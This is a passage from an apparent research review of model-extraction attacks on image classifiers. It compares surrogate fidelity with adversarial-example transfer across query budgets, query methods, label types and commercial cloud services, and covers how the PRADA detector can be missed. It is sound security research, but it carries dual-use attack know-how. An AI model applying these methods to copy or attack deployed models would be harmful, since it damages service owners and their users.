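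| Inputs | Same initial weights and image order as the victim | Same order only | Same initial weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The figures are rates of agreement, which the paper describes both as agreement among the ten copies and as fidelity to the victim. Even in the first column they stay well below 100%, which the researchers attribute to tiny variations in how a graphics processor does arithmetic. Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, found a similar limit on color photographs. They gave an existing extraction method the victim's architecture, initial weights, training images and training settings, and its copy reached 94.25% fidelity.

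On test images, the four kinds of copy in the table agree with the original at almost the same rate. On adversarial examples, they all agree with it far less often, and their rates differ by up to 8 points. Copies with high fidelity on ordinary inputs therefore still often disagreed with the original on the inputs that matter to an attacker.

These agreement figures are not transfer rates. The researchers made the adversarial examples on the victim, using the one-step method with an $\varepsilon$ of 25/255, whereas an attacker makes them on the surrogate. Agreement also includes cases where both models still classify the altered picture correctly, which are failures for an attacker.

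### Why test fidelity is high

Two models can agree on most test images because both are usually right. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) measured how much of a copy's fidelity arises this way. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10: a small network called SimpleNet, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They attacked each victim in 180 ways, varying the surrogate's architecture, the source and number of query images, and the method of choosing them. The victims returned only hard labels.

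The table gives results for surrogates that share the victim's architecture and were built with 45,000 queries drawn from CIFAR-10 itself. The last two columns split the test images by whether the victim classified them correctly.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Copy's match with the victim's correct answers | Copy's match with the victim's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
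| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.27% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34 pretrained | 97.14% | 96.49% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

The copy in the middle row is more accurate than its victim, which lacked the benefit of ImageNet pretraining. But it imitated the victim's mistakes poorly. Of the images that the victim got wrong, the copy classified about 71% correctly, repeated the victim's error on 21% and made a different error on the remaining 8%.

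Most of the copy's 93.50% fidelity can be explained by accuracy alone. By the lower limit on fidelity given earlier, models with accuracies of 93.61% and 96.67% must agree on at least 90.28% of the test images, so a network as accurate as the copy would reach at least that fidelity without ever querying the victim. Only the remaining 3.22 points could reflect anything specific to the victim.

In a broader study, *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate victims tended to yield more faithful copies, across 16 architectures and five datasets. They define a model's "extraction risk" as the fidelity an attacker's copy can reach, so a model at high risk is not necessarily more exposed to transferred adversarial examples.

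Oliynyk and colleagues did not measure transfer either, and their split should not be used as a proxy for it. A victim's natural errors tend to fall on unusual images, and Jagielski and colleagues noticed that copies agree most readily on the most typical members of each class. But an adversarial example usually starts from an image that both models classify correctly, so a copy could fail to reproduce most of the victim's natural errors and still share its sensitivity to small changes.

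### Many copies with the same fidelity

Many models can fit the same data about equally well but disagree on individual inputs, which researchers call model multiplicity. The victim's answers to a finite set of queries therefore do not determine a unique surrogate. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) applied this idea to extraction in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They extracted one surrogate per dataset with each of two attacks, then made thousands of variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its internal signals.

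On a set of chest X-rays, the variants kept about 96% fidelity to the victim, and none disagreed with the surrogate on more than 4.35% of the images. But different variants disagreed on different images, and at least one variant gave a different label for 30% to 74% of the X-rays, depending on the attack and the share of signals switched off. An attacker who has extracted a surrogate with 96% fidelity could have any one of these many variants and can't tell which from the fidelity figure alone.

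An X-ray counts as disputed if even one of the 5,000 variants dissents, so the figures of 30% to 74% are a poor measure of how often two typical copies disagree. But all the variants surround a single trained copy, and copies trained separately could differ more. Baltz and colleagues list the transfer of adversarial examples among the questions they leave open.

Some evidence suggests that a surrogate's random initial weights affect how well its adversarial examples transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained two surrogates in the same way from different initial weights and tested their adversarial examples on 100 target models. The two surrogates' transfer rates differed noticeably.

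### Agreement and transfer measured together

Moshruba and Parsa measured both fidelity and transfer for the same copies in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026). They wanted to know whether spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, resist extraction better than conventional ones. In their version, each pixel emits a pulse at each of ten time steps with a probability equal to its brightness. Because the pulses are random, the network can label the same image differently each time it processes it.

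The researchers trained a spiking and a conventional victim on each of three datasets. The attacker started with 100 images, received only hard labels and could submit up to 102,400 queries. The surrogate was always a conventional network with the same layers as the conventional victim. After extraction, the researchers altered the first 1,000 test images in 11 steps with an $\varepsilon$ of 64/255 and averaged the results over three runs. They calculated success rates over all 1,000 images and counted an untargeted attack as successful if it changed the victim's label for the original image.

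Another MNIST experiment used an attacker who submitted every input five times and kept the most frequent answer. Because repeated queries counted toward the budget, this attacker could label only a fifth as many different inputs.

| MNIST victim | Answers used to train the copy | Agreement on test digits | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | One per input | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
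| Spiking | Majority of five | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |
| Conventional | One per input | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |

The two copies of the spiking network have practically the same test fidelity, but targeted examples from one transfer about six times as often as those from the other. The majority-vote copy also matches the targeted rate against the conventional victim, although its test fidelity is six points lower.

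The likely reason is that the victim's answers were noisy mainly on inputs unlike ordinary digits. When the researchers submitted each input 25 times, the spiking victim gave its most common label 99.7% of the time on test digits but only 63.6% of the time on random noise, so repeating a query made little difference for ordinary digits. The attacker's other queries were altered images, which lay further from ordinary digits and probably got less consistent answers. Majority voting made the surrogate's training labels less noisy in the region that adversarial examples pass through, which a test on ordinary digits does not measure. This fits the earlier two-dimensional example, in which models that agreed perfectly on the data had different slopes away from it.

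The experiment's large $\varepsilon$ limits how far its results generalize. At 64/255, it is four times the usual limit for photographs, so general damage to the image may account for some of the transfer. In experiments on digits in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information* (2021), attacks from surrogates trained on fewer examples became more likely to transfer as $\varepsilon$ grew, which the paper attributes to the added noise in the image.

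The victim's randomness is a second problem. A spiking network may change its answer on its own, and the untargeted rate includes those changes as successes. The targeted rate is less affected because a random change seldom produces the chosen class. Still, 12.0% is modest, since a victim that picked one of the ten digits at random would produce the target class 10% of the time. The majority-vote comparison also covers only one dataset and one way of generating queries.

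#### Four ways of choosing the queries

The conventional victims always return the same output for the same input, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Moshruba and Parsa extracted each of them with four methods of generating new queries. Three use the surrogate's gradient to take a single step, five much smaller steps away from the current label, or 11 steps toward a randomly chosen class. The fourth changes the brightness of the whole image or the strength of its colors.

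| Dataset and query method | Agreement on test images | Agreement on random noise | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single step | 96.1% | 60.0% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, away from the label | 87.0% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, toward a random class | 98.4% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| MNIST, brightness | 83.4% | 30.9% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, single step | 77.5% | 66.3% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
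| Fashion-MNIST, away from the label | 78.7% | 35.1% | 73.3% | 24.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, toward a random class | 80.7% | 66.6% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, brightness | 72.8% | 63.2% | 63.5% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10, single step | 24.4% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, away from the label | 22.6% | 62.9% | 46.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, toward a random class | 24.9% | 60.3% | 50.5% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, color | 30.7% | 14.6% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

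On each dataset, ranking the four copies by test fidelity (their agreement with the original on test images) gives the same order as ranking them by targeted transfer, except for one neighboring pair. But the size of a gap in test fidelity poorly predicts the size of the gap in transfer. On MNIST, the copy trained with steps toward a random class has 2.3 points more test fidelity than the single-step copy and more than four times its targeted transfer rate. On Fashion-MNIST, two copies whose test fidelity differs by two points have targeted transfer rates of 24.3% and 53.7%.

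Fidelity and transfer are less closely related for the noisy victims. Three copies of the MNIST spiking network matched its predictions on 90.3% to 91.3% of test digits, but their targeted examples transferred 1.9%, 3.7% and 15.4% of the time.

Fidelity on random noise, which tests the models away from the data, does not consistently predict targeted transfer. On MNIST it ranks the four copies in the same order as targeted transfer does, but on CIFAR-10 the order is exactly reversed. Some of this inconsistency may be chance, because agreement on noise varied by up to 18 points between runs. Random noise also looks nothing like a slightly altered photograph, and two models can agree on it merely because both assign most of it to the same class.

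The most successful method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST generated its queries with the same $\varepsilon$ and number of steps as the final attack, and in the targeted case it also chose the target class by the same rule. Its surrogate was therefore trained on the victim's answers to inputs much like those the attacker would later submit. This may explain why the method's targeted examples transferred so well, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

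### Copies compared with networks trained on true labels

Adversarial examples also transfer between networks when neither was trained on the other's answers. To measure what extraction adds, one would train the same network twice on the same images, once with the victim's answers and once with the true labels, and compare the transfer rates. Three experiments approximate this comparison.

In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues measured only how closely surrogates agreed with the victim, an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained the surrogates on ImageNet photographs, using either the victim's probabilities or ImageNet's own labels. The surrogates trained on ImageNet's labels were nearly as faithful to the victim as those trained on its probabilities. Using the probabilities raised a measure of fidelity based on each model's five most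 probable classes by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. For the largest surrogate trained on the full set of images, it rose from 95.11% to 96.24%.

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares how well adversarial examples transfer from two networks of the same design. The first is a surrogate built by an attacker who has no real images. A generator network creates images for the attacker to submit to the victim, and the surrogate trains on the victim's outputs. The second network trains on the victim's real training images.

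With the iterated method on MNIST, untargeted examples from a copy trained on the victim's probabilities transferred at 96.36%, against 85.70% for the comparison network. A copy trained on labels alone did worse than the comparison network, at 64.61%. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on probabilities and the comparison network were almost equal, at 59.71% and 59.18%, even though the copy classified only 25.15% of test images correctly. The copy's perturbations were about 17% larger on average, so this comparison slightly overstates how well its examples transfer.

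The copies had their clearest advantage against a digit classifier that the team ran on Microsoft's Azure service. Adversarial examples from the copy trained on labels fooled the classifier 98.35% of the time in untargeted attacks and 71.15% in targeted ones, compared with 66.25% and 19.31% for examples from the comparison network. The Azure model was simple and had 91.93% accuracy, so it may have had weaknesses that a better network trained on true labels would not share.

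These results suggest that the victim's answers can help, but they do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the copies trained on synthetic images and the comparison networks trained on real ones. The rule for ending the copies' training also depended partly on the attack's success rate, which would favor the copies if the comparison networks had no such rule. The label-trained Azure copy needed about 20 million queries to reach its final success rate.

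In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) wanted to help owners recognize stolen copies of their models. They made adversarial examples on the victim and checked whether other networks gave the same wrong answer, whereas an attacker would make the examples on a copy and use them against the victim. They trained a ResNet20 victim on CIFAR-10, then trained more ResNet20 networks on the same images, changing only the labels. Some of these networks were trained on the victim's answers and others on the true labels.

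The labels hardly mattered for examples made by an earlier method, which places them close to the victim's decision boundary. These examples succeeded on 17.61% of tries against copies and 16.29% against the independently trained networks.

The researchers then designed examples to succeed on copies and fail on independent networks, using 18 of each to guide the search. On networks not used in the search, these examples succeeded 85% of the time against copies and 42% of the time against independent networks, at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. Copies therefore inherit weaknesses from the victim that the same network trained on true labels lacks. A copy inherited fewer of these weaknesses when the attacker replaced more of the victim's outputs with true labels.

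Much of what an ordinary attack exploits, however, is common to any network trained for the same task, and the attack does not seek out these inherited weaknesses. This is more noticeable with larger perturbations. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15, the specially designed examples succeeded 98% of the time against copies but also 75% of the time against independent networks. A researcher who uses a large $\varepsilon$ and omits the true-label control could easily attribute transfer to extraction when the attacker would have achieved it without any queries.

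### Which inputs should a fidelity test use?

Suya and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as building a surrogate whose "vulnerability space" is similar to the victim's. Agreement on unaltered test images is a poor measure of this similarity, because accurate models agree on those images anyway. Jagielski and colleagues noted that someone preparing adversarial examples would care about fidelity on perturbed inputs, though they made their claim about transfer for fidelity in general.

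The most relevant inputs for measuring fidelity are the adversarial examples that the attacker makes on the surrogate, with the same method and $\varepsilon$ as in the planned attack. On targeted examples that fool the surrogate, fidelity equals the targeted transfer rate for any number of classes.

Such a test measures transfer instead of predicting it, but even a small sample can help an attacker choose between two surrogates. Submitting 100 examples from each would estimate their transfer rates with a standard error of at most five percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the two copies in the MNIST comparison, which had transfer rates of 50.3% and 11.4% despite similar test fidelities of 98.4% and 96.1%. However, each submission is itself an attack, which the victim's owner may notice.

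A test that avoids submitting finished attacks would have to use inputs that resemble them, such as images altered by similar amounts in other directions. Only the owner or a researcher who has the victim's weights can use examples made on the victim, like those in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. Comparing gradients directly requires similar access. In preliminary tests on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues trained a surrogate to match the victim's gradients as well as its answers, and the surrogate's fidelity rose from 95% to 96.5%. They did not report whether its adversarial examples transferred better.

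## Do more queries improve transfer, and does it matter which inputs are queried?

Many published attacks differ in how many inputs they submit to the victim and which ones, and often also in how the surrogate was trained before its first query. An improvement that seems to come from a larger query budget may therefore have another cause.

### The number of queries

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* that transfer rose steeply as the query budget grew. Their attacker has no photographs, so it uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to produce 200,000 pictures from prompts that name one of the victim's classes. The attacker first trains the surrogate on these pictures with the prompted class as the label, which takes no queries. It then submits some of the pictures to the victim, once each, and trains the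 surrogate further on the answers.

On CIFAR-10, increasing the budget from 10,000 to 200,000 queries raised the surrogate's accuracy from 84.22% to 87.8% and its untargeted transfer rate from 68.79% to 99.32%. The attacker used the iterated method with an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, starting from correctly classified images. The transfer rate is calculated over all the examples the attacker made.

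The surrogate's accuracy leveled off early. It was 80.6% before any query, and the first 10,000 queries raised it about as much as the next 190,000.

It is harder to tell where transfer leveled off, because the paper does not state whether the victim returned probabilities or only labels in this experiment. In a separate test with 150,000 queries, the same attack transferred at 98.68% with probabilities and 70.79% with labels only. The 99.32% therefore suggests probabilities, in which case transfer had almost stopped rising by 150,000 queries. But the surrogate accuracies fit labels better, since a surrogate trained on probabilities reached 88.8% after only 5,000 queries. If the 68.79% came from labels only, another 140,000 label-only queries added just two points, and most of the apparent rise came from the victim returning probabilities instead of labels.

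The paper also plots a curve for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but gives no values from it. It reports 99.68% untargeted transfer on that dataset with 150,000 queries that return probabilities. This figure is doubtful because all six CIFAR-100 success rates for the new attack are exactly one percentage point above the corresponding CIFAR-10 rates, and so are all six for one of the older attacks. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

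Oliynyk and colleagues show more clearly how fidelity grows with the query budget. The table shows the fidelity of a ResNet-18 surrogate, pretrained on ImageNet, to a ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The victim returned hard labels. CINIC-10 is another image dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Source of the queried images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
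|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.50% | 88.54% | 91.01% | 92.40% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.49% | 82.24% | 84.69% | 87.52% | 89.64% |
| Stable Diffusion | 66.32% | 69.52% | 73.40% | 76.19% | 77.28% |

Increasing the number of CIFAR-10 queries from 1,000 to 5,000 added six points, while the last 25,000 queries added only one. The source of the images mattered more than their number, since 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a more faithful copy than 45,000 generated ones.

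Choosing which images to query also helped. In active learning, the attacker uses the current surrogate to pick the images whose labels should improve it most. With 10,000 generated images chosen this way, fidelity reached 78.55%, slightly more than with all 45,000. The same happened against a pretrained ResNet-34 victim, but not against the smaller SimpleNet. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, active learning sometimes made the surrogate worse, probably because a barely trained surrogate selects images poorly.

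An attacker who has only generated images may not notice that a surrogate trained on them matches the victim less often on real images. The 45,000-query surrogate agreed with the victim on 92.94% of held-out generated images but only 77.28% of real ones.

These figures measure fidelity, so they do not show how transfer grows. Oliynyk and colleagues tested transfer only briefly, using DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Between 0% and 16% of the examples transferred, and the researchers suspect the changes were too small.

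### Natural, generated and boundary inputs

Natural images are the simplest queries, but the attacker must have some that suit the task. An attacker without them can generate images instead, using either a general-purpose program such as Stable Diffusion or a generator trained during the attack. Zhou and colleagues took the second approach in DaST, training the generator to make images for which the surrogate's and victim's outputs differ. This training requires the victim's outputs throughout, which is why such attacks can take millions of queries.

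A third kind of query starts from an image the attacker already has and moves it toward the surrogate's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues introduced this method, and later studies usually write it as

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J_S(x, V(x))\big)$$

Here $J_S$ is the surrogate's loss, $V(x)$ the victim's label and $\lambda$ the step size. This is the fast gradient sign method again, but the altered image is sent to the victim for labeling. If the step changes the surrogate's label but not the victim's, training on the victim's label corrects the surrogate at that point. Each round doubles the number of labeled images.

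Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, combined all three ideas. They trained a generator to make images that resemble a small set of unrelated photographs, lie close to the surrogate's decision boundary and spread out along the borders with different classes. They then removed requirements to see what each contributed. The victim was a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 that returned hard labels.

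When the generator only had to make images that the surrogate assigned to a requested class, untargeted examples transferred at 10.16%. Requiring the images to resemble photographs as well raised this to 24.73%. Adding a requirement that they lie close to the decision boundary, or that they spread out along it, raised the rate to between 46% and 50%, and adding both raised it to 75.00%. Targeted transfer rose from 1.98% to 39.93% over the same changes. The training settings stayed the same, so the improvement is good evidence that the choice of inputs matters.

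The study's comparison with natural images is harder to interpret because the number of queries also differs. A surrogate trained on 4,000 photographs of scenes produced adversarial examples that transferred only 16.86% of the time, but it needed only 4,000 queries, one per photograph. A generator keeps making new images, and each one requires another query.

*A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) shows that the method can matter more than the number of queries. Its surrogate is a generator of adversarial examples. With 250,000 queries, it had about the same attack success as the best conventional surrogate trained on generated data, which used one million.

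### A comparison of query methods on digits and traffic signs

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of making queries with a nearly constant query budget. Their victims were small convolutional networks for MNIST digits (about 98% accuracy) and German traffic signs (about 95%). The attacker knew the victim's architecture and started with ten real images per class. Neither the victims nor the surrogates were pretrained.

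The victim returned only labels. After about 102,400 queries for digits and 110,800 for signs, the researchers used the iterated method, with an $\varepsilon$ of 64/255, to make adversarial examples from the attacker's starting images. The agreement figures below are F-scores averaged over the classes. This average gives rare signs as much weight as common ones, so it is not quite the same as fidelity.

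| How the attacker made new queries | Digits: agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Signs: agreement | Signs: targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the current label | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Several small steps away from it | 95.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| One step toward a random class | 96.8% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Several small steps toward a random class | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
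| Random change of brightness or color | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

On traffic signs, changing the colors gave the highest agreement but by far the lowest targeted transfer. Untargeted transfer there was above 98% for every method, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

The contrast remained when Juuti and colleagues tuned the step sizes. Before any synthetic queries, the sign surrogate had 32.0% agreement and 16.9% targeted transfer. Color queries raised agreement to 62.5% and transfer to 27.5%. Steps toward random classes raised agreement less, to 47.6%, but raised transfer to 84.8%.

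The researchers suspect that color changes improve agreement because the photographs of signs vary widely in contrast. But such a change shifts every pixel in a color channel by the same amount, so it can move an image with 3,072 values in only three independent directions, while an attack can change each value separately. The surrogate therefore learns about lighting from the victim's answers, but very little about the directions an attack will use.

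Steps toward randomly chosen classes produce more varied queries than repeated steps away from the current label, which tend to head for the same nearby boundary and soon overlap. This variety should help targeted attacks in particular, because the surrogate must then capture which class lies beyond each boundary, as Moshruba and Parsa note. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, color changes gave the highest agreement and targeted transfer, so the reversal on traffic signs does not hold generally.

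Queries far from real images are of little use by themselves. Juuti and colleagues also tested an older method that starts from random noise and searches along lines between inputs for the victim's decision boundary. With 102,400 queries and access to probabilities, its digit surrogate had the highest agreement with the victim on noise of all the surrogates they compared. But its agreement on test digits was only 6.3%, and its targeted transfer rate was 1.1%, about the same as for a random perturbation of the same size.

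### What a query away from the data can teach

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how a few well-placed queries can improve transfer without changing test fidelity. The data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, the victim's score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, and the perfect-fidelity surrogate's score is $x_1 + w x_2$ with $w = -1$.

Suppose the attacker submits two points just off the line and receives only hard labels. At $(0.5, -0.3)$ the victim's score is −0.1, so it answers "negative". At $(0.5, -0.2)$ the score is 0.1, and it answers "positive". A surrogate that agrees with both answers must satisfy

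$$0.5 - 0.3w < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 - 0.2w > 0$$

so $w$ lies between about 1.67 and 2.5. Its alignment with the victim is then at least 0.99, up from −0.32. Fidelity on the data was 100% before the two queries and is 100% after them, because $w$ has no effect on the line.

The location of the queries matters as well. The victim also labels $(0.5, -5)$ "negative", but the attacker learns from this only that $w$ is greater than 0.1. Hard labels constrain the surrogate most tightly when the queries are close to the victim's boundary and on both sides of it.

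The attacker doesn't know where the victim's boundary is, so it has to use the surrogate's as a guide. A gradient step moves an image in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive, which is also the direction a later attack would take. If the victim's label doesn't change, retraining on the moved image makes the surrogate less sensitive in that direction. Correcting the surrogate this way takes many queries because real images vary in many directions. The corrections may barely change the surrogate's predictions on ordinary test images.

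### Copying commercial services

Boundary queries also work against commercial services, at least for copying their accuracy. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) copied classifiers hosted by Microsoft, Clarifai, Face++, IBM and Google. The Clarifai and Face++ models were ready-made products, but the researchers had trained the Microsoft, IBM and Google models themselves using the services' tools.

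Each surrogate was a network already trained on a large image collection, and the attacker retrained only its last few layers. The researchers compared randomly chosen images with images they had altered, using a method they call FeatureFool, to lie near the surrogate's decision boundary. The table gives accuracy on test images for three increasing numbers of queries.

| Task and service | Queries | Accuracy with random images | Accuracy with boundary images | Victim's accuracy |
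|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Microsoft | 430 / 1,290 / 2,150 | 10.2% / 45.3% / 70.0% | 16.0% / 66.9% / 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Flowers, Microsoft | 510 / 1,530 / 2,550 | 26.3% / 64.0% / 79.2% | 31.9% / 72.4% / 88.1% | 90.7% |
| Offensive images, Clarifai | 500 / 1,000 / 1,500 | 65.1% / 72.3% / 76.1% | 76.2% / 87.1% / 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Facial emotions, Face++ | 680 / 1,360 / 2,000 | 26.1% / 43.1% / 58.1% | 44.0% / 65.3% / 70.8% | 72.1% |

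At the largest budgets, the queries for each of these copies cost between $1.00 and $7.65. Boundary images did better at every budget. Yu and colleagues write that this advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Between the two largest budgets, it shrank for traffic signs and emotions but grew slightly for flowers and offensive images.

*CloudLeak* is often relevant to adversarial attacks because it shows how cheaply an outsider can build a surrogate for a real product. But it reports no transfer rates, although these could have been calculated from the services' answers to the boundary images, which were adversarial examples for the surrogate.

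Boundary queries can also be easier for an owner to notice. The detector in *PRADA* measures the distances between a customer's queries, which are unnaturally regular when a program makes new images by steps of fixed size. On digits, it flagged two such attacks within 40 queries of the first synthetic image. Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need three to ten extra queries for each useful one to hide the pattern. But the detector missed the random-class attack on traffic signs at a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, and Yu and colleagues found settings at which it missed their own attack.

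### What a fair comparison of budgets must hold fixed

Two attacks that use the same number of queries are not directly comparable if only one surrogate was pretrained. Shi and colleagues gave their own attack and DaST 150,000 hard-label queries each on CIFAR-10 and found untargeted transfer rates of 70.79% for their attack and 11.94% for DaST. But their surrogate had already trained on 200,000 generated pictures with known classes, while DaST had to train its generator within the same query budget. Without pretraining, their method's accuracy after 5,000 queries fell from 81.8% to 47.9%.

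The results of Oliynyk and colleagues support the same conclusion. SimpleNet without pretraining reached 81.05% fidelity to the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch using 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries, which was lower than the pretrained ResNet-18 reached with 1,000. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

In a fair comparison, every surrogate therefore starts from the same weights, and every attacker has the same images and labels before the first query. The comparison should also report transfer before any queries are made. Shi and colleagues tested surrogates saved during pretraining and found that transfer rose quickly over the first five passes through the generated pictures, then gradually declined as accuracy kept improving. Some of the transfer at 10,000 queries must have been available without any queries, so their budget curve does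 not show how much the queries added.

Whether more queries improve transfer can also depend on how the attacker trains the surrogate. Juuti and colleagues tested Papernot and colleagues' single-step query method with its original training settings and with settings they chose using held-out data. After 102,400 queries each, the two surrogates had almost the same agreement with the victim, at 95.1% and 96.0%, but targeted transfer was 10.6% with the original settings and 28.3% with the new ones. Only the surrogate with the new settings showed a steep rise in transfer after about 12,800 queries, which the researchers attribute to dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training.

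A researcher can measure the effect of the number of queries by drawing small and large query sets from the same pool and keeping the type of answer, the surrogate's architecture and the number of training steps constant. They can measure the effect of which inputs are queried by keeping the number of queries constant and changing only the source of the inputs. The final attack should use the same method, $\varepsilon$ and starting images in every comparison. The query count should include repeated queries, such as those used for majority voting, and any used to choose settings or test finished examples.

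## Do confidence scores help more than bare labels?

An attacker learns more from each query when the victim model returns a probability for every class (a soft label) than when it returns only the predicted class (a hard label). A hard label shows only which side of the victim's decision boundary an input lies on. The probabilities also indicate which class lies across the boundary and how far away the boundary is, since a classifier is usually less certain near it.

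In the two-dimensional example, a single probability can determine $w$ more precisely than several hard labels. The victim's score is $x_1 + 2x_2$ and the surrogate's is $x_1 + w x_2$. Two hard-label queries near the boundary narrowed $w$ to between about 1.67 and 2.5. Suppose the victim instead returns the probability of "positive", computed from its score $z$ by the usual formula, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At $(0.5, -0.2)$ it returns about 0.525. The attacker inverts the formula to get a score of 0.1, then solves $0.5 - 0.2w = 0.1$, which gives $w = 2$.

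The query doesn't have to be near the boundary either. At $(0.5, -5)$, the victim returns about 0.000075, and the attacker can again solve for $w$ from that score. A hard label at the same point showed only that $w$ was greater than 0.1.

### How training uses the probabilities

An attacker can't solve for the weights of a deep network this way, so the extra information has to enter through the training loss. Write $v_k$ for the victim's probability for class $k$ and $s_k$ for the surrogate's. The cross-entropy losses for one input are

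$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log s_{V(x)}, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k v_k \log s_k$$

Bare labels are a special case of confidence scores in which the victim's chosen class has probability 1 and every other class has probability 0.

Suppose the victim is given a photograph and returns 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The table gives the losses of three possible surrogates, calculated with natural logarithms.

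| Surrogate's probabilities for cat, dog and truck | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.60 |

The first surrogate matches the victim's scores exactly, while the second swaps the scores for dog and truck. Both have the same hard-label loss, so training on hard labels does not favor the first. The third is far too confident, yet it has the lowest hard-label loss. All three answer "cat", as the victim does, so a fidelity test on this photograph would not distinguish them. An attacker who wants the victim to answer "dog" would do much better with the first.

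### Measured effects on agreement and transfer

Juuti and colleagues found the pattern this example suggests. They trained surrogates on 5 to 50 real images per class, labeled by the victim, before making any synthetic queries. Switching from labels to probabilities raised agreement on test images by only 0 to 3 percentage points but had a larger effect on transfer, as these results for 50 images per class show.

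| Victim and type of attack | Transfer with labels | Transfer with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, targeted | 16% | 20% |
| Digits, untargeted | 48% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, targeted | 25% | 35% |

Untargeted attacks on traffic signs already transferred 91% of the time with labels alone and five images per class, and probabilities added at most four points. On digits, untargeted transfer with five images per class was 20% with or without probabilities, although the researchers conclude that probabilities improve transfer in any setup. These results come from a large $\varepsilon$ of 64/255. The team's later comparisons of synthetic query methods used only labels, so they don't show whether the advantage of probabilities lasts after 100,000 queries.

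Other researchers have found that probabilities also improve the copy's ordinary predictions. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers and report that every paper comparing probabilities with labels found that probabilities produced a better surrogate, as measured by accuracy or fidelity. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which proposes a method for extracting models from hard labels, found that the accuracy of copies made by earlier methods dropped by as much as 30.50% on CIFAR-10 when the victim returned only labels.

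The choice of query images may explain much of the disagreement. The attacker in *Black-Box Dissector* submits ImageNet photographs, many of which show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the victim has to assign a photograph of a piano to one of those classes, the attacker learns little about how the victim works from the label alone, and more from the full set of probabilities. When a digit classifier is given a clearly written 7, it may assign almost all the probability to one class, so the probabilities add little to the label.

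Shi and colleagues compared confidence scores with bare labels, using 150,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim model and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. Their third attack, projected gradient descent, is closely related to the iterated method.

| Attack on the surrogate | Untargeted, labels | Untargeted, probabilities | Targeted, labels | Targeted, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 63.54% | 63.95% | 15.78% | 17.27% |
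| Iterated | 70.79% | 98.68% | 70.72% | 88.71% |
| Projected gradient descent | 66.78% | 98.63% | 66.87% | 85.85% |

Using probabilities instead of labels added 18 to 32 points for the two multi-step attacks, but almost nothing for the one-step attack. This may be because the one-step attack uses the surrogate's gradient only at the original image, while the multi-step attacks also use its gradients further from that image.

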